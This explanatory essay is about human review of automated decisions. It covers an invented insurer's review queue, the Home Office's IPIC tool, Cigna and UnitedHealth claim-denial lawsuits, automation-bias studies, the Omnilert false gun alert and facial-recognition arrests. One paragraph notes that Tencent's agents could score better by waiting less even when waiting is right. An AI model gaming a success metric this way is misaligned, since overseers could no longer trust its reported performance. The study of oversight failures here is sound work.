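Accepting delay keeps the decision with a clinician but puts the burden on patients. A new request with 1,000 ahead of it waits about three working days. After another month, the wait is about six. For a patient who needs an urgent scan, this can be as bad as a denial. Delay is tolerable during a short, unusual peak if urgent requests go first, but a queue that grows every day won't shrink unless something else changes.

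The last choice is to shorten the reviews. Ten clinicians could finish all 400 requests if each review took ten and a half minutes instead of 12. If management also wanted the backlog gone within a week, the clinicians would have seven minutes per request. This hardly looks like a choice, because the code and policy stay the same and every decision still has a clinician's name on it. But clinicians in a hurry will probably skip the attachments first, since those take time to open. The insurer should therefore set a realistic review time and calculate staffing from it, rather than divide the available hours by the number of requests.

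How managers measure performance can also encourage shorter reviews. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes AI agents at the Chinese technology company Tencent whose work sometimes has to wait. Of 1,624 tool runs, 78.6% succeeded if waiting counted as a failure, and about 83.7% if it counted as correct behaviour. A team judged by the first number can improve its score by having its agents wait less often, even when waiting is right.

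### Cases that never reach a reviewer

When there is a backlog, the order of the queue begins to determine who gets treated. Suppose clinicians finish 350 requests a day and the software sorts the queue by predicted review time, shortest first. Complicated requests stay at the bottom because new, easier ones go ahead of them every morning. After 20 days, the 1,000 waiting patients are mostly those with complicated illnesses, who remain untreated even though no one has denied their requests. Sorting by urgency and then by waiting time avoids this, because every request eventually reaches the top.

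Hiring software often goes further and removes people from the list. An article in Chief Talent Officer, a publication for HR managers, gives the example of a job with 600 applicants. An AI tool marks 450 as weak matches, and the manager sees only the other 150. The manager chooses whom to hire, but the tool has in effect rejected three quarters of the applicants. Companies can arrive at this gradually. The tool first summarises applications, then ranks them, then somebody hides the lower ranks because there are too many, and finally the software sends the rejection emails. Each step is a small change to a setting, so nobody approves automatic rejection as a whole. In a 2022 survey that the article cites, 64% of HR professionals said their tools automatically filter out unqualified applicants.

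Health insurers also route cases with software, so Stacie Sutter, a hospital billing executive, objects when they say that AI doesn't deny care. In TechTarget, she says clinicians used to check random samples of automatically approved requests but now examine the cases the software sends them. Without those samples, an insurer can't tell whether the requests it stops are weaker than the ones it lets through. Sutter wants insurers to publish approval, denial and overturn rates for both groups.

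The insurer can get that comparison back by also sending a random 5% of its automatic approvals to clinicians. That is 30 requests a day, or six hours of work, which raises the number of clinicians it needs from 12 to 13. If 2% of the approvals are wrong, clinicians will find about 12 mistakes in 20 working days, enough to estimate the true error rate at roughly 1% to 3%. The software has to draw the sample at random because a sample chosen by the model would miss the same kinds of mistakes that the model misses. The insurer also has to protect those six hours when the queue is long, because the sample is easy to cut when skipping it delays no patient.

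The employer can do the same with its 450 hidden applicants. Suppose the manager reads 30 of them, chosen at random, and wants to interview two. That suggests about 30 good candidates among the 450, although the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from a handful to nearly a hundred. The manager can now interview those two, but the others stay hidden until somebody lowers the cutoff or lets the manager search the whole list.

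## Designing the review screen so that the person decides

Unlike the employer's 450 hidden applicants, Request 417 reaches a clinician who has full authority to decide it either way. But the screen can still make one answer much easier to give than the other.

### The Home Office's accept and reject buttons

The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies fixed "business rules", rather than a machine-learning model, to migrants' records and recommends a next step, such as preparing someone's removal from the country. An official then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

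Rejecting an IPIC recommendation takes more work than accepting one, according to a complaint to the ICO by the campaign group Privacy International (2025). The complaint is based largely on training materials the group obtained through freedom of information requests. Officials have to enter a reason when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. After a rejection, they also have to make sure that IPIC doesn't pick up the case again for the same step. For several uses of the tool, including removals, officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, although a wrong acceptance probably does the migrant more harm.

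Privacy International calls these features "design nudges" and argues that they encourage rubber-stamping, especially when the Home Office is trying to clear a backlog. It cites the department's evaluation, which found that officials accepted recommendations more often than under earlier systems. That could also mean that IPIC's recommendations were better. The evaluation also found that officials chose the catch-all reason "not listed" disproportionately often when they rejected a recommendation. The menu may have lacked the right reasons, or officials may have chosen "not listed" because it was quickest.

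In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on one of the group's information requests, the Home Office replied that IPIC only makes recommendations, that the department encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that it sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It also said that accepting a recommendation doesn't start the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework systems. This separates the recommendation from its effect and means that accepting takes some work too, but it protects the migrant only if the person entering the action looks at the case again. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* also refers to "punishing targets" and casework backlogs. Even without a target for acceptances, a target for the total number of cases would encourage staff to use whichever button is quicker.

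The ICO accepted the Home Office's description in November 2024, but only to decide whether the department could withhold documents. It did not rule on whether the human review satisfied data protection law. Privacy International asked it to do so in a complaint on 18 August 2025, and to either stop the Home Office from processing migrants' data with IPIC and a second tool or make it comply with the law. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* treated the complaint as the start of an investigation. In December 2025, though, Privacy International wrote in *International Migrants Day 2025* only that it hoped the regulator would investigate. The ICO appears not to have published a ruling since.

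The ICO's general position has since become clearer. The draft guidance in its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiting manager who sees each candidate's score as red, amber or green, reads the green applications and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. An official who accepted an IPIC recommendation after a glance would seem to be in the same position, but the ICO hasn't applied its example to IPIC. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the regulator planned to publish final guidance in the summer of 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described it as forthcoming.

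### Two insurers in court

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system, PxDx, checked the test or treatment on each claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. If they didn't match, the claim went to a doctor for a signature. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, compared with 60,000 hours at the 12 minutes per claim that the invented insurer allows.

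Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool without AI, that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that nobody is refused care because the check comes after the treatment. The last point does distinguish PxDx from prior authorization, although the patient may still get the bill. Cigna didn't explain in its reply how a doctor could examine a claim in 1.2 seconds.

Patients suing Cigna in California accuse its doctors of using PxDx to deny thousands of claims in bulk without meaningful medical review, according to the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). In March 2025 the judge let the lawsuit proceed but dismissed the legal claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that by August 2026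 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and both sides were still gathering evidence. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

The second insurer, UnitedHealth, has a tool called nH Predict that estimates how long an elderly patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a prediction of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. An employee with that target has a strong reason to follow the prediction even if the screen is neutral, so a better screen design would probably not have helped.

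UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. The patients' lawyers say that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed. By their own account, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest, so the reversal rate can't be treated as the error rate for all denials.

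The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes the lawsuit as a proposed class action over the use of nH Predict to deny care in breach of patients' insurance agreements. The surviving claims depend on UnitedHealth's promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to the trade publication Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose records on whether it had designed the tool to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360 (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then moved the deadlines for expert evidence and class certification. In August the patients opposed a new defence that UnitedHealth wanted to add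 after the deadline, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). Neither the Minnesota court nor the one in California has decided who or what made the denials.

### The clinician's own judgement first

The insurer's screen could show "suggests denial" as soon as the clinician opens request 417, or only after she has recorded her own answer.

Answering first makes people more independent. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose which ingredient of a meal to replace to reduce its carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to answer before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. They also liked their screens less, which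 matters if managers choose software by asking staff what they prefer.

Reviewers who record their own answer before seeing the AI's are more independent of it, but not necessarily more accurate. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. They had apparently become attached to their first answer.

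*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues, found little difference between showing clinicians an AI system's opinion from the start and showing it after they had given their own. The 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases and scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, against 75% with ordinary resources such as search engines. However, the AI in this trial was good. The order probably matters more when the model is wrong, and the insurer's review is meant to catch those cases.

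Having the clinician answer before she sees the model's answer therefore seems worthwhile for denials, where the insurer wants her own judgement as well as the model's. It also leaves a record of her initial view, which would be useful evidence of independent review under rules like Colorado's. If it adds a minute to each of 400 reviews, the insurer needs about one more clinician.

Nearly every request is in the queue because the model suggested denial, so the clinicians can still guess the hidden recommendation. Even with the 30 randomly chosen approvals that the insurer adds each day, a clinician who always guessed "denial" would be right for about 93% of the 430 requests. To bring that down to half, the insurer would have to add 400 approvals a day instead of 30, which would nearly double the work. Telling the clinicians how often their colleagues approve requests from this queue would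 take less work and partly help. If they saw a figure of 20%, for example, they would at least know that a request isn't bad just because it's in the queue.

The insurer could also show the clinician the model's output only if her first answer is "deny". She would see the model's reasons and any documents it couldn't read, then confirm or change her answer. If her first answer is "approve", the software would save it as the decision. The model's suggestion could then no longer lead her to reverse an approval, but the insurer would lose some money on requests where the model had found a good reason to refuse and she had missed it.

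### Prefilled answers and drafts

A developer might preselect "Deny" to save a click, because the clinician will probably choose it anyway. But then a tired clinician who only presses "Save" has denied a treatment. Preselected options strongly influence people in general. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies and found an average effect of about two thirds of a standard deviation. Leaving the field empty takes the clinician a second longer, but it requires them to make a choice.

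Prefilled text is harder to resist, because rewriting a paragraph takes much longer than changing a selection. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians used AI drafts to answer 18 patient messages. The researchers put errors in four of the drafts. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, and between 35% and 45% of them sent a given faulty draft unedited. The sample is small and no patient's health was at stake, but the participants were practising doctors doing a familiar task, and a real inbox would hold more than 18 messages.

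The Home Office's second tool shows how a form can leave out an answer altogether. The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool helped officials review whether people on immigration bail should go on wearing GPS ankle tags. Privacy International describes three problems with it:

- The tool could recommend keeping the ankle tag or moving the person to a device that isn't attached to the body, but never ending the monitoring.
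- The review forms that it generated had no standard text for ending the monitoring either.
- The text that they did contain stated that the tool had already considered proportionality, which was the question the official was supposed to think about.

The Home Office ended monitoring in 0.9% of cases over three months in which it used the tool for every review. The form may not be the cause, since the department might have kept nearly everyone on monitoring anyway. Still, officials with a long queue are unlikely to choose an outcome if they have to write their own form for it. The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that the tool saved work, but Privacy International has a letter from May 2024 that mentions a recommendation from an automated tool.

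The clinician's screen should list every outcome she may issue, including partial approval, at the same size, with none selected. After she has decided, a program can draft the letter to the patient, using her reason rather than the model's. This saves clinicians hours of typing the same sentences about physiotherapy.

### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

Under IPIC's rule, a reviewer must give a reason only for rejecting the model's recommendation. The rule has an innocent explanation, since developers can use those reasons to find and fix the tool's errors, but it also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. At the insurer, where agreeing with the model nearly always means denying treatment, a clinician would have to justify approving treatment but could deny it with one click.

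Asking for a reason in both cases removes the imbalance, but at 30 seconds each, 400 reasons take three hours and 20 minutes a day. Reviewers may also just write "agree with recommendation" every time. Experiments on accountability suggest that its effect depends on what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 181 students do a simulated flight task with a fallible automated aid. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of the errors typical of automation bias. Making them accountable for other things didn't have this benefit. The study is old and its participants were not professionals, but its results fit the reports that UnitedHealth employees had to answer for how closely they kept to the prediction.

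The most sensible rule for the insurer is probably to require more work for a denial than for an approval, whether or not the clinician agrees with the model. The clinician can approve a request by clicking one reason on a short list, but to deny it must write a sentence naming the coverage rule and the documents they checked. For request 417, "no physiotherapy; checked referral, consultation notes and six-page scan" takes a few seconds to type and would be hard to write honestly without having opened the scan. The sentence also gives the patient something to dispute. A clinician can still lie or paste in yesterday's sentence, but someone could discover this later by comparing the reason with the file.

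This makes approving slightly easier than denying, so it is a nudge too, but it fits the insurer's rule that only approvals can be automatic. For an employer with ten interview slots to fill, a nudge in either direction does harm, so the screen should require equal effort to select or reject a candidate.

### Batches and single cases

The former Cigna doctor could sign 50 claims in ten seconds only because the software let a doctor sign many at once. A batch button can cut the time per case almost to zero without any clinician deciding to be careless, because she only has to trust the sorting.

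Batch decisions are reasonable when one fact settles every case. If an employer cancels its insurance on 1 June, a claims employee can check the cancellation once and then close 50 requests for treatment after that date. Even then, one patient may have joined a spouse's plan on 2 June and still be covered. Medical necessity is different for each patient, so the software shouldn't offer a batch button for it. It can still save time by grouping the day's requests for back scans, so that the clinician recalls the coverage rule only once but decides each request separately.

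Showing cases one at a time isn't enough by itself. The testers in Anthropic's experiment saw each permission prompt separately and still let most of the dangerous commands through. Part of the difficulty is that people miss things they rarely find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a bit like airport staff screening bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. A more accurate model's remaining mistakes can therefore be harder to catch. If one in a hundred of the insurer's recommended denials is wrong, a clinician who reviews 35 a day meets a mistake about once every three days.

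Some developers disable the "Deny" button for a minimum time. That prevents a review of 1.2 seconds, but a clinician can spend the wait looking at her phone. Blocking a denial until she has opened every attachment is a little better, because she has to open a page before she can read it. But if a file has 200 pages of hospital records, she will learn to click through them. For long files, a search box probably helps her more than another restriction on the button.

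### Evidence first or score first

A score at the top of the screen affects how people read everything below it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with a suggestion that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to 46%.

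Training in AI doesn't seem to prevent people from being misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked on six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice. For half of them, the researchers had put errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% on average, against 85% for the group with error-free advice.

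Showing an explanation next to the score is a popular remedy, but it doesn't work very well. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the screen also showed which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, which should have revealed the bias, accuracy was still about nine points below their unaided level. Many of the clinicians may not have known how to read such an image, and a written explanation might do better, though a fluent one can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

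For the insurer, a summary written by the model has the same weakness as the score. The model missed the physiotherapy notes on request 417, so its summary will leave them out too, and a clinician who reads only the summary will reach the same wrong answer. The original documents should come first, starting with any that the model couldn't read:

```
Request 417, version 1: MRI scan of the lower back
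Coverage rule: physiotherapy must come first

Documents
  Scanned attachment, 6 pages     NOT EVALUATED by the model
  Referral letter, 1 page         evaluated
  Consultation notes, 3 pages     evaluated

Your answer:  ( ) Approve   ( ) Approve in part
              ( ) Deny      ( ) Ask for documents
Reason:       ____________________________________

Recommendation: hidden until you have answered
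```

The law may also require something like this. Privacy International cites a 2023 judgment of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had investigated the fraud signals. The court found the human review was only a "symbolic act", because it had not covered all the relevant information and the drivers had no chance to give their side. A better screen could have shown the reviewers all the relevant information, but it would not have let the drivers respond. The clinician likewise needs a telephone number or a form through which the doctor's office can report what the file leaves out.

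Showing the evidence first slows review and can be a nuisance in easy cases. A clinician who has seen 30 requests for the same knee brace will want the AI's recommendation at the top. If the insurer finds that she is right to want it there, that is a better reason to put knee braces in the automatic lane than to change the screen.

### Whether human review helps at all

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology policy, thinks better screens don't address the main problem. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 policies that require people to oversee governments' algorithms. He argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them, and that they follow bad advice, override good advice, and add their own biases. He also argues that the policies still make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can buy a tool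 that nobody would trust on its own, assign an official to oversee it, and blame the official when something goes wrong.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since produced strong evidence for the first objection. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. Those whose system discriminated by gender were as likely to follow its advice as those whose system was built to be fair, so human oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. Choices made with the fair system were less biased, though the professionals' own preferences still affected them. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues found much the same among 528 Americans choosing job candidates. Without a biased AI, the participants picked white and non-white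 candidates about equally often. With a severely biased one, they followed its preference in up to 90% of cases.

These participants saw one case at a time and couldn't tell how the system treated people overall. A reviewer who sees only request 417 can't notice that the model refuses patients of small clinics more often. Someone has to count refusals across cases to find such patterns, but it doesn't have to be the reviewer.

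A person and an AI together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found an average loss of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to choose between options, which is what a reviewer does. Adding the AI tended to help when the people were better on their own, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make the result worse.

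This is a serious problem for anyone who defends review on the grounds of accuracy, but it is less damaging for the insurer. The combinations did beat people working alone, on average. The experiments also mostly count all mistakes equally, while the insurer wants its clinicians to catch one kind, wrongful denials. Suppose 20 of the 400 recommended denials are wrong. If clinicians correct ten of them but also approve 30 requests they should have refused, the total rises from 20 mistakes to 40. The insurer has lost perhaps $30,000, and ten patients get a treatment they needed. Many people, though perhaps not the insurer's shareholders, would consider that a good trade.

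The best-known evidence in favour of human review comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide whether the county should investigate a report of a child at risk. For a while, the software miscalculated some scores because of a technical fault, and the workers didn't know. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores the workers saw with the correct ones. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it needed a supervisor's approval.

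These were real decisions by experienced staff, which is a big advantage over most of the experiments. The study can't show how many children were better off as a result, because it measured whether the workers agreed with the correct score and not what happened to each child. Unlike most participants in the experiments, the workers had talked to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they knew things that the score did not reflect.

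Later research in the same county partly supports both sides. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues calculated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation. With the workers' decisions, the gap was nine points. But when Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed and observed workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), they found that organisational pressure, as well as workers' knowledge of the family, affected how far workers relied on the score. A worker who expects to be questioned about every disagreement with the score will disagree less often, regardless of what she has heard on the telephone.

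Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool for *Better Together?* (2025). Children had fewer injuries that needed hospital treatment when the social workers deciding on their cases could see the algorithm's score. The workers didn't simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that they spent more of their discussions on facts the algorithm left out.

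Green's first objection therefore seems right about reviewers who see only what the model has seen, but too strong about those who know more. His second objection holds in both cases, because an organisation can advertise its human reviewers without checking whether they catch the model's mistakes. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. The insurer could gather such evidence by hiding a few known mistakes in the review queue. If its clinicians miss most of them, a ten-minute call with the patient's doctor may help more than redesigning the screen.

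## Passing results to other systems without losing their status

Even when a reviewer correctly rejects an AI's recommendation and records that decision, someone who saw the recommendation earlier may still act on it. This happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. Taki Allen, then 16, was eating a packet of Doritos outside the school with friends after football practice. The county's schools run Omnilert's gun-detection software on their security cameras, and it flagged the object in his hand.

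The timeline below comes mainly from Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and community update* (2025), a joint statement with the police. The number of recipients comes from The Banner, a local news site. The software's confidence, the first check by Omnilert's staff and the dispatch time come from a later lawsuit, as International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* describes it.

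| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Just before 7:04 p.m. | The software is 90% confident that the object is a gun. Omnilert's own staff look at an image and forward the alert |
| 7:04 | The alert goes to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police officer look at the images, see no gun and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local station |
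| 7:21 | The police send officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

The officers drew their guns, handcuffed Allen and searched him. They found only the crisp packet. Allen and three friends sued in November 2026, alleging that the police handcuffed and searched all four.

The review worked, because people with authority correctly rejected the recommendation within two minutes. Eleven minutes later, the principal acted on it. By the time the recommendation reached the patrol cars, it had become a report of a person with a weapon, and the wording didn't show that it came from software or that anyone had cancelled it.

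### Alerts sent "for awareness"

Under the county's procedure, its safety staff validate or cancel each alert, and they call the police only if they validate it. But principals and other staff received the same alerts before that check, "for awareness purposes", according to the joint statement. This was the design fault, because few principals could treat a picture of a student apparently holding a gun as background information.

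The cancellation came too late to undo this. Omnilert says in TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) that everyone who received the alert was also told of the cancellation. But the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image. The Banner reports that Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed the cancellation only after talking to the police.

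The district and Omnilert both defended the system. According to GovTech's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*, Superintendent Myriam Rogers said the program "did what it was supposed to do" because it raised an alert for people to check. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, an Omnilert spokesperson said it had "operated as designed". They have a point, because software that searches thousands of cameras for guns will flag some harmless objects, and the review exists to catch them. But the design also included the list of people who received alerts, which the district had configured, according to the lawsuit. By November 2026 Omnilert had apologised to the students and told TMZ that a cancelled alert needs to stay cancelled.

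Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, cites the inspector general's finding that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce about 400 alerts, and fewer than four would need the police. Matthews points out that the rest weren't all mistakes, because some involved replica guns or objects worth a closer look. Still, a principal who receives an unchecked alert should almost never call the police about it.

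The best reason to send it anyway is that a real gun, though rare, is an emergency. If a student is about to shoot, a principal could lock the doors in two minutes. Charles County, also in Maryland, still sends Omnilert's alerts only to its security team. Its safety director told The Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that the district had had no false positives. Baltimore County has far more students, so the comparison doesn't prove much. A compromise would be to tell the principal at once that safety staff are checking something and that students should stay indoors, and to send the picture only after the check.

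### Facial recognition leads

Omnilert's alert could at least have carried a clearer warning that nobody in the district had checked it. But a warning may help little, as facial recognition shows. Police departments commonly treat a match as a lead, which suggests whom to investigate but isn't enough to justify an arrest.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed he hadn't been at the bank. His lawsuit says the department's policy treats matches only as leads, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). In November 2026 a federal judge let the case against the detective go ahead, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The court hasn't yet decided whether the detective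 relied only on the match.

In another case, software at the West Fargo police in North Dakota matched Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, to a woman in a surveillance video of a bank fraud. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that West Fargo described her as a "potential suspect with similar features" and passed this to the police in neighbouring Fargo. A Fargo detective compared the video with her driving licence and social media photos, and she spent more than five months in jail. Fargo's police chief later said that his department doesn't use facial recognition and wouldn't have allowed it. A department that bans a tool also needs a rule for handling results from other departments that use one.

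Sheriff T.K. Waters of Jacksonville, Florida, had said that he would probably throw anyone out of his office who offered a software match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. His office's software then returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match for a man who had sold a stolen car. Richardson lived 400 miles away and was at work at the time, but he spent 86 days in jail, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The sheriff's office denies that the match was the deciding factor, but the only other technique Reason could identify was a photo line-up.

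A line-up largely repeats the software's match, though it looks like independent evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) explains why in a lawsuit over another arrest in the area. If the software picks the wrong person, it picks someone who resembles the criminal. The police then add photos of people who resemble this suspect but may look less like the criminal than the suspect does, so the witness has a good reason to choose the wrong person.

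The ACLU has found at least 15 people whom American police arrested since 2019 after false face matches. These cases show that calling a match a "lead" doesn't by itself prevent an arrest. They don't show how often police ignore the warning, because nobody counts the leads that detectives check properly and drop. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, proposes a better test, which is to ask what reliable evidence would connect the person to the crime without the software's suggestion. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed to a similar rule that requires independent evidence for a warrant.

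### TransUnion's sanctions alerts

An older case shows the same problem in business software that didn't use AI. TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus, sold an extra service that compared customers' names with the US Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others that American businesses may not deal with. It compared only first and last names, so anyone who shared a name with someone on the list got an alert on their credit report.

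In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in California. His report carried an alert that his name matched one on the list. The salesman refused to sell him the car, saying he was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought it in her own name. The alert was accurate about the names, but the salesman took it to mean that Ramirez himself was on the list.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts, and the case reached the US Supreme Court as *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion argued that the alerts weren't technically false because they identified people only as potential matches. The court replied that being labelled a "potential terrorist" does much the same kind of harm as being labelled a terrorist.

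However, the court ruled by five votes to four that only 1,853 of them could claim damages over their inaccurate files. TransUnion had sent these people's reports to businesses. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but TransUnion hadn't sent it to anyone during the period in question, and the majority saw no concrete harm in an alert that stayed in a database. The ruling concerns who may sue, not how to build software, but it suggests that the invented insurer should focus most of its effort on the point where a record leaves the company.

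### Sending only decisions by default

By default, the insurer's downstream systems should receive decisions and nothing else about the outcome. For request 417, the MRI scan, the doctor's office learns at 9:02 that the request has arrived, at 9:03 that it is pending review, and at 3:40 p.m. that a clinician has approved the scan. The office never learns that the model suggested denial, so the receptionist can't cancel the appointment because of that suggestion.

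The receptionist may still guess what the model recommended. Automatic approvals arrive within a minute, so if a request is still pending at 9:10, the model probably didn't suggest approval. The insurer could hide this by holding every answer until the evening, but then 600 patients would wait longer for the sake of the other 400. It would be better to tell doctors' offices what share of pending requests clinicians eventually approve. If it is one in five, the receptionist has a reason to keep the slot.

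Some people need the recommendations, such as the team that measures the model's accuracy. They should get them through a separate feed (a stream of messages that programs can subscribe to) that requires its own permission. Developers then have to request access, which gives someone a chance to ask why they need it. The permission should expire after a period such as a year, because subscriptions for pilot projects tend to remain after the projects end.

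A single feed for recommendations and decisions, with a field in each message to tell them apart, would take less work but, like the `reviewed` flag, is safe only if every receiver checks that field. The insurer can't inspect other organisations' code to confirm that their receivers do.

Permissions can't stop people from passing results on. According to *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, the Kenwood principal sent a screenshot of the original alert to the school's police officer. If the software had printed "NOT YET CHECKED, 7:04 P.M." across the picture, the warning would have been in the screenshot too. The officer might then have asked what had happened in the 13 minutes since.

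### Names for messages and unknown statuses

A message should be named after the thing that has just happened. The names on the left below are invented, but they resemble what a developer in a hurry might choose:

| Misleading name | What has happened | Better name |
|---|---|---|
| `gun_detected` | Software flagged an object | `object_flagged_for_check` |
| `suspect_identified` | Software found a similar face | `similar_face_found` |
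| `request_denied` | The model suggested denial | `recommendation_issued` |
| `status_changed` | A clinician approved the request | `decision_recorded` |

Clear names matter even more for messages than for stored fields, because a developer at another company may see only the name and a few examples. The final name on the left isn't false, but every receiver has to work out whether the change was important. Even a good name doesn't always prevent misunderstanding. In the Ramirez case, the salesman misunderstood "Name matches a name on the list", although it describes exactly what TransUnion's software had found.

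Receivers have to do their part as well. Suppose the letter program contains one of these two rules:

```
Unsafe
  if the outcome is "approved":   send an approval letter
  otherwise:                      send a refusal letter

Safe
  if the outcome is "approved":   send an approval letter
  if the outcome is "denied":     send a refusal letter
  otherwise:                      send nothing and alert a developer
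```

Both programs work until the insurer adds an outcome, such as "withdrawn" for requests that the doctor has taken back. The unsafe program then refuses the treatments in those requests, although nobody decided to refuse them. The safe one stops until a developer adds the new outcome to it. Withdrawn requests pile up in the meantime, so the insurer should announce new outcomes a few weeks ahead.

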